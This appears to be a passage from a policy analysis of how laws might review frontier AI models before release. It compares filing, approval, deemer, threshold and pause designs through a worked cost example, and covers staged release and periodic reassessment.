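Suppose three developers finish their results on the same day and one team reads them one at a time. Each model has a similar flaw. In the threshold design, one model is above the threshold, and the team reads its results first. Under early filing and the deemer, the team keeps reading after launch. The table gives the total days for all three models.

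| Design | One model: days exposed | One model: days delayed | Three models: days exposed | Three models: days delayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report after release | 50 | 0 | 240 | 0 |
| File at release | 29 | 0 | 177 | 0 |
| Early filing without approval | 0 | 16 | 88 | 48 |
| Approval without a deadline | 0 | 16 | 0 | 138 |
| Approval with a deemer | 0 | 16 | 88 | 48 |
| Approval above a threshold | 0 if above, 15 if below | 16 if above, 0 if below | 120 | 16 |

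With one model, early filing and both full approval designs give the same result, because the review ends just in time. The results differ when the office is overloaded. Approval without a deadline prevents all exposure, but the last developer waits until day 90. With a deemer, two of the three models launch on day 30 before anyone has read their results, as they would under early filing. But a deemer may also lead customers to think that officials have checked an "approved" model. If reviewers stop reading once a model counts as approved, its flaw could last much longer than the table assumes.

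The earlier calculation of what a month of waiting is worth also gives a cost for each of these days. Under its assumption of a 5 percent chance of a serious flaw that would do $4 million of harm a day, a day of exposure has an expected cost of $200,000, while a day of delay costs $300,000.

| Design | Expected cost, one model | Expected cost, three models |
|---|---|---|
| Report after release | $10.0 million | $48.0 million |
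| File at release | $5.8 million | $35.4 million |
| Early filing without approval | $4.8 million | $32.0 million |
| Approval without a deadline | $4.8 million | $41.4 million |
| Approval with a deemer | $4.8 million | $32.0 million |
| Approval above a threshold | $4.8 million if above, $3.0 million if below | $28.8 million |

For one model, filing on day 0 and launching on day 14 as planned costs the least, because the reviewer gets a two-week start without delaying the launch. Holding the model back for the remaining 16 days of review would cost $4.8 million and avoid only $3 million of expected harm. The delay becomes worthwhile once expected harm exceeds $320,000 a day, which means that a flaw with a 5 percent chance of occurring would have to cause more than $6.4 million of harm a day. This supports requiring approval for only the most dangerous models.

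The ranking of the designs depends heavily on how much harm a flaw would do. If a flaw in each of the three models would do $40 million of harm a day, early filing would cost about $190 million, and approval without a deadline would still cost $41.4 million. The threshold design would then require approval for all three models and produce the same long queue. This design saves time only if most models fall below the threshold.

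Johnson reported that Anthropic chose a six-week delay for its newest model. Those 42 days are much longer than the 16-day wait for one model, but shorter than the 46 and 76 days that the second and third developers would wait for approval without a deadline. Anthropic had already found a weakness, however, so its choice doesn't show that a developer with no known problem could easily accept the same delay.

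### Which models should need approval

A threshold based on computing power is simple to apply but goes out of date. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) explains that the computing power used in a model's initial training has become a worse guide to its abilities, because developers now get more from reinforcement learning, a later kind of training, and from letting the finished model compute for longer. Its definition of frontier AI covers systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. That definition moves with the technology, but it would exclude a model that fell further behind only because others had improved, even though that model could still be dangerous.

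Officials may leave a threshold alone for too long. In insurance, Caracciolo notes that Canadian provinces rarely reconsider their 5 percent band. Anthropic (2026) recommends in its Advanced AI Framework that the criteria for covered developers be reviewed at least once a year. Khan warns that an agency can't rewrite binding rules at will, because US law requires it to consult the public and give reasons. Those steps take time, but they make it harder for a company to shape the threshold privately.

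A developer can also avoid a threshold by dividing a large improvement into several updates, much as California insurers could split a large rate increase. The law should therefore compare each update with the last version that officials reviewed, not the last version released. It should also set a separate threshold for each kind of risk, because an average can hide one dangerous ability.

Anthropic's framework has a useful definition of a large change, although the framework uses it to decide when a developer must publish a new system card. A model qualifies if it is materially more capable than the developer's earlier models in any listed risk area, or if it is released with materially weaker safeguards than a comparable model. The second condition matters because weaker safeguards can make a model more dangerous even when it is no more capable.

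Someone still has to decide which category a model belongs in. If developers file results for all their frontier models early, the reviewer can challenge that decision before launch. Otherwise a wrong classification may be discovered only after launch, as in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

### Drafts, formats and published times

Two weeks is a short time for serious testing. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) reports that the EU Code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most external model evaluations. That is about four weeks, close to the 30 days in the example. A launch on day 14 leaves ten business days. With less time, evaluators struggle to design good tests or bring out a model's full abilities, so they have little confidence in their results.

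Early drafts of the results could give the reviewer enough time without delaying the launch. Suppose the first 20 days of the review can use an earlier snapshot of the model and only the last ten need the final version. If the reviewer starts 20 days before the results are final, the reviewer finds the flaw on day 0, the developer fixes it by day 9 and the review ends on day 10. The model launches on day 14 with no delay and no exposure to the flaw. This works only if the snapshot resembles the final model, so the developer would have to explain what changed.

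*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes even earlier notice, with developers telling the government about planned frontier training runs. Developers would later have to submit a risk assessment before training, and might eventually need approval, as operators do for rocket launches. A training run already takes a lot of planning, so a short notice would add little work. But a risk assessment written before training can't include test results from the finished model, so it can help the office schedule its reviewers more than it can help them judge the model.

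A standard report format would save reading time. If it cut the review from 30 days to 25, the three models' total wait under approval without a deadline would fall from 138 days to 108. Reuel and colleagues found that, in paired reports from developers and outside evaluators, the developers had filled in none of the fields needed to reproduce a test, and the outside evaluators had filled in 16.6 percent. Their proposed format links each overall score to the exact test, subset and scoring rule behind it. It doesn't require every field, because forms that require too much have rarely been adopted. A regulator could require the few settings needed to repeat a dangerous-capability test and leave the rest optional. It should still read the developer's reasoning, which is hard to record in a form.

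Published review times would let outsiders see whether an AI office was becoming a formality or an obstacle. With about 24 models a year, the office could publish the dates of filing, each request for information, each reply and the end of the review for every model. This would avoid the gaps in the insurance figures, and the office could do it even when the findings had to stay secret.

Developers could gain from such a record too. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that hospitals, banks and ministries adopt AI slowly because they can't show who checked a system, who could have stopped it and who is responsible for the outcome. If a completed review helped answer those questions, faster adoption would offset some of what developers lose by waiting.

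### A power to pause

With early filing, officials learn about a flaw but can't do anything if the developer refuses to fix it. A limited power to pause a release could let them act. In the example, the reviewer finds the flaw ten days before launch, so officials would have time to use that power.

The FRONTIER Act shows how a law could limit this power. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, internal use or release after finding that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and expire after 90 days unless the secretary renewed it with a new finding. Each order would have to state its reasons and the conditions for lifting it. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary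 would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

Under these time limits, the restriction ends if officials fall behind, whereas delay under an approval law usually keeps the product off the market. To keep a model off the market through repeated extensions, as California did with insurance rates, officials would have to make and defend a new finding each time.

But the bill's standard is very high. The flaw in the example would take 250 days to cause $1 billion of damage, and the bill counts only damage from a single incident. Officials would have to leave it to the developer to fix such a flaw, which it might do in response to a public finding or the threat of a lawsuit.

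Anthropic's framework offers another way to limit discretion. Khan compares it to aircraft certification, but its text gives lawmakers several options, and none of them clearly requires approval of every release. In one option, an agency could act only on four grounds:

- The developer hasn't completed or published a required report or evaluation.
- The outside evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
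- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer's assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards.

The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrected the violation or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. It might have to ask a court for each remedy. The ground about time and access is especially useful because it gives a developer a reason to start the outside review early, even if the law sets no waiting period. But officials couldn't act on their own assessment of the risk, so they would depend on an evaluator to find and report it.

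The June shutdown of Anthropic's models shows why the law should state the grounds. The order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using the models, and the company complied by cutting off every customer. *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* argues that more unexplained orders of this kind would make companies slow to release new models. LawAI, a legal research group, objects that the government used powers designed for other purposes and gave the company no due process. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) notes that the country has not settled who should make such a decision or what evidence should trigger it. These objections are more to the power being undefined than to its existence, so written grounds, expiry dates and a hearing would answer much of them.

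### Staged release and later updates

A developer can also release a model to a few partners during the wait. Suppose the partners get the model on day 14 and the public gets it on day 30, and that partner access provides a quarter of the usual daily benefit and creates a tenth of the risk. At the break-even point, where launching on day 14 and waiting until day 30 both cost $4.8 million, the staged release costs about $4.1 million. Staged release is most useful for models near this point.

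The choice of partners matters because they get an advantage over their competitors. Published criteria, such as experience in defending important software, would leave less room for favoritism than the customer-by-customer approval that McNeal and Stan reported for GPT-5.6. The preview stage should also have an end date, or it could become an approval requirement that no legislature had passed.

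A review before launch cannot be final. Britain's AI Security Institute and *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) both recommend testing a model again when its tools, independence or operating environment change. A law could require developers to report these changes immediately and small improvements at regular intervals.

Anthropic proposes requiring each developer to report on all its models at least every six months. Axios quotes a proposal to assess the most capable models inside each company regularly, perhaps quarterly. Quarterly assessments of five developers would total 20 a year, and the office could space them evenly so it needed less spare capacity. Scheduled assessments would also cover internal models that are never released to the public. But a model could be trained and released between two assessments, so developers would still need to file early.

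### Objections to the leading designs

Supporters of filing at release can argue that officials don't yet know enough to justify making anyone wait. Singer and colleagues defend California's law partly as a way to produce the missing evidence. But the public may use a flawed model while the reviewer is still learning about it. Supporters can reasonably reply that a developer can fix a model quickly on its own servers, but this doesn't hold for a model with published weights. Officials' lack of knowledge is also an argument only against compulsory waiting, not a reason to hold back finished results. A developer that has results on day 0 loses little by sending them to a secure government office that day instead of on day 14.

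If developers must file early but don't need approval, they can read a serious warning and launch anyway, which is the weakness Khan sees in OpenAI's proposal. A power to pause launches would solve this if officials finished reading in time. If they didn't, a model would launch with its flaw undiscovered. The law could reduce that danger by requiring the office to read the riskiest filings first, complete any unfinished reviews after launch, and disclose which models had launched before their reviews were complete. Customers with sensitive systems could then decide to wait for the review.

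A more political objection to approval above a threshold is that it would favor established companies. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has accused Anthropic of using fear to get rules that suit it, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that the company's June proposals would bring more accusations that it wanted to protect its dominance. Khan similarly calls the evaluations and audits in OpenAI's plan a tollbooth for any startup that reaches the frontier. The government could pay for the review and help small developers with the paperwork, without exempting their most dangerous models. This would only partly answer the objection, because the delay from even a free review would hurt a startup with little cash more than a large company.

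Approval also requires a judgment about whether a model is safe, which today's tests can't fully support, and a reviewer who demanded proof of safety could refuse every model. The law could instead make approval depend on facts that a reviewer can check: whether the developer ran the required tests, whether outside evaluators had enough time and access, and whether the developer fixed the serious flaws they found. Some dangerous models would still be approved, but this rule would stop developers from launching with a known serious flaw or skipping the tests that might reveal one.

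The remaining difficulty is capacity, since an office that can't keep up with its reviews would delay approvals. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* suggests that governments could begin with lighter rules and strengthen them as evaluators mature. Carpenter and Ezell's warning applies here, since the worst harm might come before the rules are strengthened. A law could limit that risk by putting early filing and the power to pause into effect immediately, and by setting a date for approval above the threshold to begin. Congress would then know how many reviewers it had to fund by that date, and the published review times would show whether the office was ready.
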